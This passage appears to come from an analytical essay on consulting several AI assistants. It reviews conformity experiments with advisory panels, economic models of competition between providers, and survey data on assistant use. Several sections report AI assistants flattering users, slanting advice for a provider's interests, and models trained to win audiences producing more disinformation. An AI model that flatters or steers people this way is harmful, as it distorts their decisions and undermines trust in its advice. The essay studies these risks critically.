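| Dating | 42% / 44% | 59% / 68% | 37% / 35% |

People gave way to the panel much more often when its advisers agreed, but whether the panel was right made little difference. On two tasks, people gave way slightly more often to a unanimous panel that was wrong than to one that was right. A dissenting adviser made people less likely to change their minds, whether the change would have been good or bad. Following unanimous panels more often could still improve accuracy, because they are right more often than divided ones.

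There are two reasons for caution about the gap between 21% and 60%. First, each adviser was wrong on only 15 cases, so the 21%, which covers cases where all three were wrong, rests on at most 15 cases per person and probably far fewer. Second, Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign the votes at random, so whether the trees agreed depended on the profile, and a profile that misled all three may also have left people unsure of their own answer. An experiment could avoid this second problem by showing different people the same profile with different votes.

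### Accuracy gained by counting

For judgments about strangers' incomes, it is reasonable to think that following unanimous panels is a good policy if it gains a person three correct answers in a hundred, even though the person will occasionally give up a correct answer.

Autonomy of judgment, however, requires a person to weigh reasons, and these participants seem to have responded mostly to how many advisers agreed. They had a written explanation from every adviser and still gave way to wrong panels nearly as often as to right ones. Someone who judges this way depends on whatever produced the agreement. In the experiment, it came from programs that failed on different cases. In ordinary use, advisers could agree because they share a source, or because one company runs several named characters on the same model. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that AI systems are easy to copy and that someone could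 use them to create an "artificial majority". Examining the advisers' reasons gives a person some defence against this, but counting how many agree gives little.

Following a majority can be sensible. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, where people take agreement as evidence, from normative conformity, where they go along to fit in. Participants described both: one wrote that when the AI kept presenting a different view, "the majority seemed more correct", and another wrote, "I felt I had to go along". Most people reported little pressure, though. Average ratings of how pushy the AI seemed never exceeded 1.6 on the scale from 0 to 6, even on the income task, where unanimous panels overturned most correct answers. Users therefore can't count on feeling pushed when they give way too easily.

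The participants also rated how far they had made the decisions on their own initiative. On the income task, the average was 3.87 with one adviser, 3.14 with three and 4.21 with five, so people felt least in charge with three advisers, the panel size that improved accuracy most. The evidence for this is weak. The study compared panel sizes on ten questionnaire items for each of three tasks, and this was the only significant result among those 30 comparisons, when one or two would be expected by chance alone.

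A second study gave 88 new participants three advisers with faces, names and a conversational tone. Accuracy and reliance did not change, but on the income task the rating for own initiative was back at 3.87. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that human-like cues softened the authority of a machine on a numerical question. This supports the finding less than it seems to, because they compared the new participants with the same 30 people who had given the low rating in the first study. If those 30 were unusual by chance, that would explain the differences in both studies.

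### The same arguments from more speakers

More advisers usually bring more arguments, so it is hard to tell whether people are moved by the number of advisers or by the arguments. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) separates the two. In this experiment, 93 people talked with one, three or five AI agents about whether self-driving cars should be allowed on the roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. The researchers wrote the agents' arguments in advance and gave every participant the same arguments in the same order. Only the number of agents who took turns presenting them differed.

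When the agents disagreed with participants, people who talked to three agents moved 0.51 points toward the agents' side on a six-point scale, while people who talked to one moved 0.16 points away from it. Three agents also shifted opinion more than a single agent did on video games, but not on self-driving cars. Five agents did not shift opinion significantly more than one. When the agents agreed with participants, people who talked to five ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to three, though neither group differed reliably from those who talked to one.

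The share of participants who reported feeling pressure to agree rose from 3% with one agent to 12% with three and 20% with five, though these were only one, four and six people. The arguments did not seem any more convincing when more agents presented them. One participant compared the five agents to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". Part of the pressure came from a host agent, which pointed out that the others all agreed. Three assistants in separate browser tabs don't point this out, but a service that puts them all in one conversation might.

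Three agents sometimes changed people's minds when one agent giving all the same arguments did not, even though the extra agents added nothing to weigh. For the patient's neighbour, who has to vote on the bus tax, this is a clearer case of lost autonomy than the income task, where the advisers' agreement was at least some evidence of the right answer.

A single AI can also strongly influence people's moral judgments if it gives reasons. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. Some heard answers from six other people on a video call, who were working for the researchers. Others heard a synthetic voice that gave only its answers, or one that added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the answers they heard contradicted the usual moral judgment. The researchers measured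 conformity on an index where lower scores mean more conformity. The average score was 1.12 with the six people, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that did not.

The "AI" was a set of recordings that an assistant triggered by hand, and participants gave no answer of their own before hearing it. It is also unclear how the reasons affected participants. They may have weighed the reasons, as autonomy requires, or the mention of an ethical principle may simply have made the voice sound authoritative. An experiment comparing good reasons with bad ones could distinguish between these explanations.

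People may be harder to persuade when their choice has real consequences. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and some with another person, while a control group decided without advice. Neither kind of conversation changed how much participants chose to give. No one had more than one adviser, so the study did not test whether three assistants all urging the same gift would have had more effect.

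### Second opinions that slow people down

Most people who compare assistants will probably use two. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments on that situation. In the first, 428 people judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of them. Some also saw another person's verdict on every review. When that second adviser usually agreed with the AI, people followed the AI's wrong verdicts 12 percentage points less often, but they also rejected its right verdicts 6 points more often.

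These effects could still add up to more errors, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Over 100 reviews, people would avoid about 3 errors on the 25 that the AI got wrong and make about 4.6 new ones on the 75 that it got right. Lu and colleagues found no significant change in overall accuracy, however. If people responded the same way to any AI, a second opinion of this kind would help only when the main adviser was less than about 66% accurate. The better the patient's first assistant is, the more she may lose by doubting it whenever another one disagrees.

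The second opinions were also rather poor. The published agreement rates imply that the second advisers who usually agreed with the AI were right on about 72% of the reviews, and that those who disagreed most were right on only 42%, worse than chance. Participants also hurried, spending a median of 176 seconds on the whole session, although the 20 reviews came to well over 5,000 words. Many must have skimmed and used disagreement as a shortcut, as a busy user might, but someone who spends an evening reading about her knee could do better.

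In the second experiment, with 516 people, some participants believed that the second opinion came from another AI. These opinions were actually the same human verdicts as before, and the label made no significant difference. In two of the four versions, people with a second opinion were significantly less accurate than people without one. Lu and colleagues did not ask participants for an initial answer in any of the experiments, so their figures can't show how often people abandoned a correct one.

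People with only one AI adviser often keep their own wrong answer when the AI is right. Berger and colleagues found this in over 41,000 judgments. When the AI disagreed with someone, people took its advice only 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Their procedure sends these disagreements to a second person who has not seen the AI's answer. The second person agreed with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong.

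In 100 typical cases, the person and the AI would disagree on about 34, and the AI would be right on 21 of those. People who saw the advice would end up right on between 17 and 18 of the 34, and the second person would be right on 21, the same number as always siding with the AI. The procedure therefore gains much of its advantage by overcoming people's reluctance to change their minds, and it does this by taking the final decision away from the first person. A hospital may well want that for skin cancer, but the voter would be unlikely to let a neighbour cast his vote whenever an assistant disagreed with him.

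Explanations from the AI did not remove the problem. The independent procedure was still more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with people who saw explanations as well as advice. It was less accurate in three, all from a study of fake hotel reviews in which people working alone did hardly better than chance.

### Ten answers from one model

A user can also get several opinions by asking the same model repeatedly. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed each of 19 people a single GPT-4 answer, a set of ten answers, and a set of ten with similar passages highlighted. They hoped that seeing the variation would discourage people from trusting the model too much or treating it as human. With so few participants, they found no statistically significant effects. In interviews, some people took agreement among the ten answers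 as a sign of accuracy, although a model can repeat the same mistake in every answer. One said that the overlap "makes me feel like it's pretty reliable".

One of the test questions shows a better way to use disagreement. Of three unrelated people, Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The question is which of the three has an elder brother. Of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce, eight begin by naming Keira, who can't have an elder brother. The other two correctly name Clarissa.

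A reader who sides with the majority, eight answers to two, gets the puzzle wrong, and one who becomes less confident because the answers differ is no closer to solving it. But a reader who checks the reasoning of the two dissenting answers against the puzzle will see within a minute that they are right. Two of the eight answers that begin with Keira even go on to argue that Clarissa has the elder brother. The patient's question is harder to check, but she can take a similar approach. If one assistant recommends exercise because her pain is recent, she can ask whether it is recent and whether that matters.

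### Who bothers to ask?

In all of these experiments, the extra advice appeared automatically. In Lu and colleagues' third experiment, which had 336 participants, people had to click a button to see it. Only 34% to 39% of those who had the button used it even once in 20 reviews. Those who did use it clicked slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, but the difference could be due to chance.

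Second opinions may help more when people choose to ask for them than when they always receive them. The 31 people who asked at least once and whose second adviser usually agreed with the AI followed wrong AI advice 47% of the time, compared with 61% for similar people who had no button for requesting a second opinion. They did not reject right advice significantly more often. However, the sample is small, and people who choose to ask may differ from others in ways that matching on age, education and similar traits doesn't capture.

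In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) varied how much effort it took to get a second opinion. In their game, 69 people on a university course acted as city managers and forecast figures such as the number of applications for a municipal grant. The screen always showed advice that they believed came from the city's own AI system. In ten of the rounds, they could also get a forecast from a "personal AI" by typing in a code before time ran out. The researchers had written all the forecasts in advance.

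People obtained the optional advice in 50.7% of rounds when the code had four characters and 24.6% when it had ten. Much of the drop came from failed attempts. With the longest code and the shortest time limit, people made 58 attempts and obtained only 27 forecasts. The share of rounds in which people tried to get advice fell less, from 54% to 42%. The codes also got longer as the game went on, so tiredness and different tasks may have contributed to the drop.

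Differences between people were more striking. Twenty of the 69 never got the optional advice, and three got it every time. In the two rounds with the shortest code, 28 people got it neither time, 12 once and 29 both times. If everyone had been equally likely to get it in each round, about 34 people would have got it once. Consulting a second adviser therefore looks more like a habit some people have than a choice they make for each question. That weakens any argument that users will compare assistants specifically when it matters.

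When both forecasts appeared automatically, people's final forecasts put an average of 35% of the weight on their own first estimate, 37% on the city's system and 28% on the personal AI. This kind of compromise is easy with numbers, but the patient has to decide either to have an operation or not.

A second opinion may also change the first adviser's advice. Liu and Sinchaisri model an adviser that can predict a rival's advice but not whether the user will consult the rival. The adviser does best by shifting its advice in the opposite direction from the rival's error, and by shifting it further when the user is more likely to consult the rival. Suppose the true figure is 500 and the rival will give 440. If the first adviser gives 560, a user who averages the two gets 500, but a user who never consults the rival is left with 560. In the experiment, the city's system corrected for the other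 AI's errors this way in some rounds. Final errors averaged 24.9 with the correction and 30.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The adviser in the experiment aimed for accuracy, but the model applies equally to one that aims to steer the user toward a conclusion of its own.

### How to consult several assistants

The patient should write down her own answer and her main reason for it before she reads any of the advisers' answers. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these experiments randomly assigned some people to answer first and others to see the advice first. Answering first is also clearly not enough alone, since everyone in the Tokyo experiment did so and unanimous panels still overturned most of the participants' correct answers on income. But the note can help her notice that she has changed her mind and ask which new fact or argument persuaded her.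 If she can't name one, she was probably swayed only by how many advisers disagreed with her. The voter can do the same by writing down how much he cares about bus riders and about shoppers on low incomes.

If all the assistants disagree with her, she should check her answer again before giving it up. A unanimous panel is often right, so she shouldn't dismiss it, but people are also most likely to abandon a correct answer when the whole panel disagrees with them. She could ask one assistant for the strongest case for her original answer and see whether the others' answers had accounted for it. She might find that none of them had been told about her earlier blood clot.

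If the assistants disagree, she should read the dissenting answer first and look for a claim in it that she can check. If she only became more hesitant, she would reject good advice along with bad. She should also choose her advisers carefully, since a weak second adviser can draw her away from a good first one. Three assistants are probably enough for most purposes, because five did no better in the one experiment that compared the accuracy of different panel sizes. People often don't bother to ask for a second opinion, so it would help her to decide in advance which kinds of question always need one, such as any decision about surgery.

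### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies tested how people use answers from current assistants made by rival developers. The panels consisted of decision trees, scripted characters or human verdicts labelled as AI. Real assistants write longer, more fluent answers, respond to objections and have reputations. These differences could make a unanimous panel even harder to resist, or give users more material for spotting a weak argument.

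The panel experiments were also single sessions, the longest averaging under an hour. Over several months, the patient might learn which assistant to trust on medical matters, or she might start to read only the first answer. A useful trial would randomly assign people to use either one assistant or three for real decisions over six months. It would include some questions that the researchers knew all three assistants got wrong.

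Questions of value, such as how to vote on the bus tax, would need different measures because researchers can't score the answers as right or wrong. Researchers could ask voters to state their priorities before consulting anyone, then check whether their votes fit those priorities or whether they can explain why their priorities changed. They could also ask voters to make the best case for the other side, and see whether those who had used three assistants did it better than those who had used one.

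## Does competition keep providers from steering users?

Unlike the programs and scripts that advised participants in those panel experiments, a company that runs an assistant could gain a lot from steering its users. It might sell advertising to clinics that operate on worn knees, or its owners might want the bus tax to fail. Economists have long asked whether competition between self-interested persuaders leaves the listener better informed, and computer scientists have recently applied their theory to AI assistants.

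### Persuasion without lying

The theory starts with a single persuader who never lies. In a model that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011, the persuader decides in advance what evidence to gather, and the listener sees both the plan and the result. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives a courtroom example. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge wants to reach correct verdicts. A defence lawyer, who always prefers acquittal, sets up an investigation that clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. A cleared defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the judge gives them the benefit of the doubt. She acquits two-thirds of all defendants, although only one-third are innocent. She knows exactly how the investigation works, but its results give her too little information to do better. An assistant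 that reports only the results of surgery can steer a patient in the same way.

A second sender can help because it can add to what others reveal but can't take any of it away (Gentzkow and Kamenica 2016, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*). For example, a prosecutor who can order his own investigation has a reason to expose guilty defendants whom the defense lawyer's investigation cleared. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, where every sender can run any investigation at no cost, the listener never ends up with less information when senders stop colluding, when more senders join or when their interests become more opposed. In the laboratory, Wu and Ye (*Competition in Persuasion*) also found that two competing senders revealed more in total than one did.

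Competition can leave people less informed when each competitor can reveal only some of the relevant information. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, imagine two companies, each selling a drug that works well for one consumer in five. Half of the consumers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy a drug only if it will probably work for them. Each company can either reveal for whom its own drug works or reveal nothing. If both stay silent, each sells to 25% of consumers, and if both reveal, each sells to 34%. But if only one reveals, it sells to 20% and its silent rival sells to 40%. Each company therefore does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, and consumers learn nothing. If the two companies formed a cartel, they would reveal everything. The problem also disappears if each company can publish tests of the other's drug, because each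 would then have a reason to reveal what its rival withholds.

AI assistants can mostly avoid this trap because any of them can discuss surgery, exercise and the interests of a rival's sponsors. They more closely resemble the silent drug companies when only one of them has the relevant facts, such as the patient's stored records or a journal that its provider has licensed exclusively. The model also assumes that no sender can drown out another with useless messages, which is less reasonable for a patient with three long answers to read than for a listener with unlimited time.

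### A condition on the whole market

In a paper first released in September 2025, Collina and colleagues ask when competition between providers would serve a user as well as an assistant that fully shared her aims would. In their model, the user has to choose an action without fully knowing the facts that determine which one is best. Several providers know more about those facts, and each has its own preferences about what she does. Each provider first fixes how its assistant will converse, as a company does when it releases a trained model. The user learns how every assistant behaves, consults them and acts. The researchers then look at the Nash equilibria, in which no provider could get more of what it wants by changing only its own assistant.

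No single provider has to share the user's aims. Instead, some weighted mix of the providers' aims has to come close to hers. For every action a and every possible state of the facts y:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here u(a, y) is how good the action is for the user, and Uᵢ(a, y) is how good it is from provider i's point of view. The weights w are nonnegative and add up to 1, c is a constant, and ε is the largest gap that remains. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults assistants sponsored by drug companies. Each assistant favours better treatments but also its sponsor's drugs. Since each drug has only one maker, these biases cancel out in the average if every maker sponsors an assistant.

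Suppose the patient has two providers. Both want her knee to get better and value her recovery in the same points as she does. But the first counts an extra 1 point if she has surgery, and the second subtracts 2 points if she does. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the biases cancel:

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2) = 0

The mix now matches her aims exactly, and competition can correct slanted advice. If her assistant sends too many patients to surgery, the second provider gains by offering an accurate assistant, because patients recover better and fewer have surgery. If her assistant sends too few, the first provider gains by offering an accurate one. She would switch to the accurate assistant in either case, so the slant can't last.

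Now suppose the second provider also favours surgery, by 2 points. Any weighted average of +1 and +2 lies between 1 and 2, so no choice of weights removes the bias. The constant c can't remove it either, because it applies to both surgery and exercise. Suppose also that surgery is better by half a point for six patients in ten, and exercise is better by half a point for the other four. Both assistants recommend surgery to everyone. If the first provider told the truth to the patients who should exercise, it would gain half a point from each patient's better recovery but lose a full point because the patient skipped surgery, and the second provider would lose even more. Neither has a reason to change, and a patient who knows only the average odds will follow the advice. Four patients in ten get the wrong treatment, and adding a hundred more providers with the same kind of bias would not help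 them.

Competition therefore doesn't remove a bias that all providers share. One likely example is a bias toward using AI assistants at all. Every provider benefits when the patient brings her next question to an assistant instead of a physiotherapist, so none has an obvious commercial reason to discourage her from doing so too often. The political leaning that researchers have found in most American models could be another example.

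The condition also requires the mix of providers' interests to include the user's own. If one provider cared only about selling operations and the other only about preventing them, their biases could cancel, but neither would care whether the user's knee got better.

### Three guarantees

Collina and colleagues prove three main results, which differ in how the user behaves. In the first, she consults every assistant and makes the best possible use of what they tell her. If a single assistant with exactly her aims could show her which action is best, then in every equilibrium she loses at most 2ε compared with having that assistant. In the example with biases of +1 and +2, the smallest possible ε is 0.5, so the theorem guarantees only that she loses no more than 1 point.

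For competition to protect users, the providers have to respond to one another. In the courtroom, suppose that the prosecutor, who always prefers a conviction, and the defence lawyer each act as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no further information would convict everyone. The defence lawyer clears half of the guilty. A judge who listens to both is right two-thirds of the time, no more often than if she convicted everyone, even though the prosecutor's and defence lawyer's aims add up exactly to hers. A patient who consults two assistants with opposite biases could likewise learn very little if neither provider has adjusted to the other.

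The second result allows for a less calculating user. At each turn of the conversation she honestly reports how good she thinks each option is, and at the end she usually but not always picks the one that looks best. The result assumes that her information and the providers' information are substitutes, so that having one makes the other less useful. She loses a little more than in the first result, because her estimates and her choice are both imperfect. The conversation may also have to be very long. For a choice between two options, the published bounds guarantee an estimation error of at most 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1), with 90% probability, only after about 60 trillion exchanges. Real conversations might reach that accuracy much sooner.

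In the third result, the user evaluates all the assistants and then uses only the one that serves her best. She again comes within 2ε of what an ideal assistant would give her, this time without any assumption about how much such an assistant could teach her. This version is the most relevant to the many people who settle on one assistant. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Its listener also deals with a single sender of her choice, and she gets the full benefit of the senders' information as long as the senders are even slightly unsure of one another's preferences.

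In all three results, providers care about what the user finally does and gain nothing from having her as a customer. Real providers also earn money from subscriptions and advertising, which gives them another reason to offer what she wants. This helps her only if she wants accurate advice.

### Do such mixes exist?

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of imperfect models can come close to a user's aims. In the first test, the "user" was a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which rated 1,000 moral scenarios as "an everyday person with common sense" would. The researchers created 100 imperfect providers by rewording that instruction. The best weighted mix of all 100 had a squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single provider. In the second test, the target was people's average ratings of films, and the best mix reduced the error by 71% to 75%, depending on whether the weights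 had to add up to 1. A plain average did poorly in both tests, and on films it was worse than the best single model.

The third test used real answers to opinion polls. It compared nine language models with 50 randomly chosen people on each of four sets of questions about American culture and politics. The best mix of models again came closer to a person's answers than the best single model did, and adding models generally improved the match.

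A group of models can therefore surround a target that none of them hits, but it is less clear that companies do. In the first two tests, all 100 providers were the same underlying model with different instructions, and a model's film ratings are weak evidence of what its maker wants viewers to do. The tests also measured average error, while the main condition concerns the largest error for any action. The simulations of competition itself were small, with at most six providers and nine possible actions. In these simulations, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and adding a second provider usually brought a significant gain.

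The paper also gives a reason to expect the condition to hold. If every developer aims at the user's interests and misses at random, the misses tend to cancel out. But that can take many developers. Even with only two actions and two possible states of the facts, the paper's formula requires 254 of them for a 95% probability that their plain average is within 0.1 of the user's aims. A better-weighted average might need fewer. The misses also have to be independent, and the errors that current models share suggest that developers often miss in the same direction.

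A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), considers users who want different things. It shows that if providers can tailor their assistants to each person, then under a similar condition every user does about as well as with an ideal assistant that knew what all the providers know. If each provider has to offer everyone the same assistant, competition can leave everyone uninformed. In one example, two providers know the answer that two users, Ann and Ben, need. The first provider wants Ann to have it but cares more about keeping it from Ben, and the second has the opposite preference. Neither can tell one user without telling the other, so both reveal nothing.

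Personalisation therefore protects users in this model, whereas Marchal and colleagues expected it to make omissions worse. The conclusions differ because the model assumes that each user picks the assistant that leads her to the best decisions. If she picks the one she most enjoys talking to, providers will tailor their assistants to be enjoyable instead.

### An honest user can still reward slant

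To choose the best assistant, a user has to know how each one behaves. The patient could try several, but she can't tell whether a confident answer about knees is right. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) shows that when readers can't tell whether a report is right, a news outlet may slant its reports toward what they already believe, even if they want only the truth.

Suppose, similarly, that the patient thinks there is an 80% chance that exercise is better for her than surgery, and that a new assistant is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or mediocre (right 60% of the time). If it recommends exercise, she should raise her estimate of the chance that it is excellent from 50% to 59%. If it recommends surgery, she should lower that estimate to 31%, because a mediocre assistant is more likely to contradict a belief that is probably true. A provider that wants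 to look reliable therefore has a reason to recommend exercise even when its evidence favours surgery.

This changes if the patient learns which treatment was right. If it was surgery, an assistant that recommended surgery rises to 63% in her estimation, and one that recommended exercise falls to zero. Gentzkow and Shapiro accordingly predict less bias when consumers get independent evidence about what happened, and find that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias. They also predict more bias in stories whose outcomes take time to emerge, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006). The patient will wait two years to see how her knee turns out, and she will never learn how it would have done with the other treatment.

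Users may notice some slant without knowing the truth, as people in the experiment by Velez and colleagues seem to have done. But the chatbot in that experiment argued against their views. A chatbot that slanted its answers toward their views might well have kept them as users.

### When people like to be agreed with

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers enjoy seeing their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant stories to please them. In their model, when readers share the same beliefs on a topic, competition lowers prices, but all the newspapers slant the same way. When readers disagree, as on divisive political issues, newspapers divide the market between them and slant their stories toward the extremes.

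Mullainathan explained the second case to Harvard Magazine (2006) by comparing newspapers to sellers on a beach. If a second seller sets up next to the first in the middle, they can compete only on price. Both do better by moving apart, one toward each end, where customers will pay more to avoid a long walk. In the same way, a paper with a strong slant can charge more to readers who dislike the alternative. Competition therefore tends to give someone who reads only one paper more slanted news.

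But Mullainathan and Shleifer also find that someone who reads all the newspapers could get an unbiased view. In their model, accuracy depends more on how much readers differ than on competition. If one assistant leans toward bus riders and another toward shoppers, the voter who consults both can learn each side's best points. If he consults only the one that matches his first instinct, he may be worse off than with a single assistant that had to keep everyone reasonably satisfied. And if nearly everyone in town dislikes new taxes, all the assistants may slant their answers against them.

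David Baron's model in *Persistent Media Bias* shows that competition can fail to eliminate slanted news even when nobody enjoys it. Readers in the model are sceptical of biased news and will pay less for it, but a company can still profit by letting its journalists slant their stories. The bias can even be greater with competition than with a monopoly.

### Do users choose the assistant that agrees?

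People seem to like agreeable assistants. Sharma and colleagues' study of sycophancy found that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people on advice about personal conflicts. People who received flattering answers were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the answers as better, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again.

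In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because the assistant had become too flattering. The company later explained that it had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training the update, and that people who tried it before the release had seemed to like it. Many users complained publicly after the release, which suggests there is also some demand for candour.

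Training a model to win over an audience can also make it less truthful. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer to a competing version. The models got better at winning, but misleading or harmful content increased in most of the comparisons, despite instructions to stay truthful. The share of one model's social media posts containing disinformation rose 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8%, while the other model's share fell 29%. Misrepresentation in sales pitches stayed below 3%. Real people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%, so the training also made the pitches more persuasive to humans. These models were selling things, though, and a patient asking for advice doesn't expect the one-sidedness that a buyer expects from a sales pitch.

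The most direct test of how people choose between AI advisers, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), gives a more complicated picture. The researchers measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then had them read eight dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children, with replies from three AI advisers. For each person, they worked out which option her values favoured. One adviser, the full ally, recommended that option and gave reasons based on her values. Another recommended the same option for reasons she cared less about. The third, a friendly opponent, used her values to argue for the opposite option. For example, it told someone who cared most about her family to take the promotion, because the extra money was how she would look after her children.

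When asked which adviser they would rather consult, people chose the friendly opponent 40% of the time, about 8 percentage points more than the full ally and 10 more than the adviser with the unfamiliar reasons. People who only wanted to hear their favoured decision repeated would have chosen the friendly opponent least. But the researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire. Someone who values family may already have been leaning toward the promotion, in which case the friendly opponent was agreeing with her. Participants also saw all three replies together, while a person with one assistant sees only its reply.

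The preference weakened when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks. The balance between the full ally and the friendly opponent shifted about 13 points toward the full ally, and no adviser was a consistent favourite. Participants chose no adviser 12% of the time for consultation, but 38% of the time when the AI would act on their behalf.

The result suggests that people prefer an adviser who takes their values seriously to one who endorses their decision. This is encouraging for autonomy of judgment, since such an adviser gives them something new to consider in terms they care about. But it could also make steering easier. A provider that wants the voter to oppose the bus tax could have its assistant appeal to his concern for poorer riders, perhaps by arguing that the money would be better spent on cheaper fares. He might well prefer that assistant to one that agreed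 with him.

### Does it pay to be different?

Competition might also lead providers to offer models that differ more and so share fewer errors. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, argues that when people use AI to make content that competes for customers or attention, the market favours models with varied output. Suppose two writers each use a model to choose a subject for a children's book. A book about dragons would earn 10 and one about otters 6, but writers who choose the same subject split its earnings. If both models suggest dragons, each writer earns 5, so either one could earn more by switching to a model that suggests otters. A model that looks worse on its own can therefore be worth more in a competitive market. Raghavan tested the idea by having language models play Scattergories, a word game that rewards correct and unique answers, and concludes that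 AI is unlikely to keep making content more alike in competitive markets.

The argument is strongest for creative work, where a user loses out if others produce the same thing. A patient with a bad knee loses nothing if a thousand others get the same correct advice, so she has no reason to pay more for an unusual answer. Providers can gain by differing on political questions, but they may do so as the newspapers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model do, by slanting toward opposite groups of readers. Such differences help a voter if he compares assistants, but do little for him if he just picks the one he finds most agreeable.

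### Where rivalry helps and where it flatters

A programmer who asks an assistant for code finds out within minutes whether it runs. Praise for his design won't make up for code that crashes, and he can try another assistant the same afternoon. Competition should reward accuracy on questions that users can check this quickly, whatever the providers' motives.

Competition can also help against slant that comes from a provider's owners, sponsors or government. Chicago Booth's *Truth in Media* explains that competition can correct this kind of slant in news if consumers value the truth, but that its effect is less clear when consumers want the slant. If a chain of knee clinics sponsors one assistant, a rival without that sponsor can win users by pointing out what the first assistant leaves out.

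The patient values the truth but can't judge the assistants herself, so competition will help her only if someone else judges them. For example, a medical body could test each assistant on past cases whose outcomes it knows and publish the scores. Providers would then have a reason to compete on how accurate their advice about knees is, rather than on how right it sounds to people who have already made up their minds.

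No test of that kind can show the voter how much bus riders should count, so he may prefer the assistant that shares his instincts, and providers will compete to be that assistant. The incentive to flatter is probably strongest when a user has quarrelled with her sister. The assistant hears only her side, she would like to be told that she was right, and the damage from bad advice may take years to show. If one assistant tells her to apologise and she switches to another that takes her side, she has shown both providers which kind of advice keeps customers.

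## Why do many people settle on one assistant?

The patient can compare two assistants, or drop one that flatters her, only if she is willing to use a second. Most people who use AI assistants have tried several but use one for most tasks. Estimates of how strong this tendency is depend on what researchers count.

### Users, main assistants and subscribers

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults in June 2026 who had used at least one assistant in the past month. In that month, 86% had used ChatGPT and 77% had used Gemini, so at least 63% must have used both. Claude and Microsoft's Copilot each reached about a third. The average respondent had used nearly three of the eight assistants in the survey.

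The market looks more concentrated when people name their main assistant, which Zou defines as the one that handles most of their tasks. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58%, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. About two-thirds of the people who used ChatGPT made it their main assistant, compared with a third of Gemini's users and a fifth of Claude's. Zou works at Profound, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers. She recruited the participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and weighted the answers to match the ages and education of AI users. But people who do online studies may still try more software than others do.

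Far fewer people pay. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, used card records covering 174 million American consumers and 114 billion transactions. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic, and nearly all subscribers had plans costing $30 a month or less. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that the main analysis kept only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, to make it likely that the records included their main card. That left 82 million consumers. The records don't show free accounts or employer-paid plans.

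Surveys find many more subscribers. According to Recon Analytics, a market research firm, about one AI user in four pays. Since roughly half of American adults use chatbots, that would be about one adult in eight, four times the card figure. Workplace plans, services from other companies, and app store purchases that don't show the provider's name may explain part of the gap. By either estimate, most users pay nothing, so subscriptions are a poor guide to where people go for advice.

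News stories about market share usually count users in another way. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* cites estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT had 46.4% of users worldwide at the end of May 2026, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at 1.1 billion monthly users and, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026), Claude at about 245 million. Given those shares, both figures imply a total of about 2.4 billion, which seems to count a person once for each assistant she uses. Counted this way, ChatGPT's share in Zou's survey would be 29%, although 86% of participants had used it. ChatGPT's share can therefore fall when its users add a second assistant, even if none of them leave.

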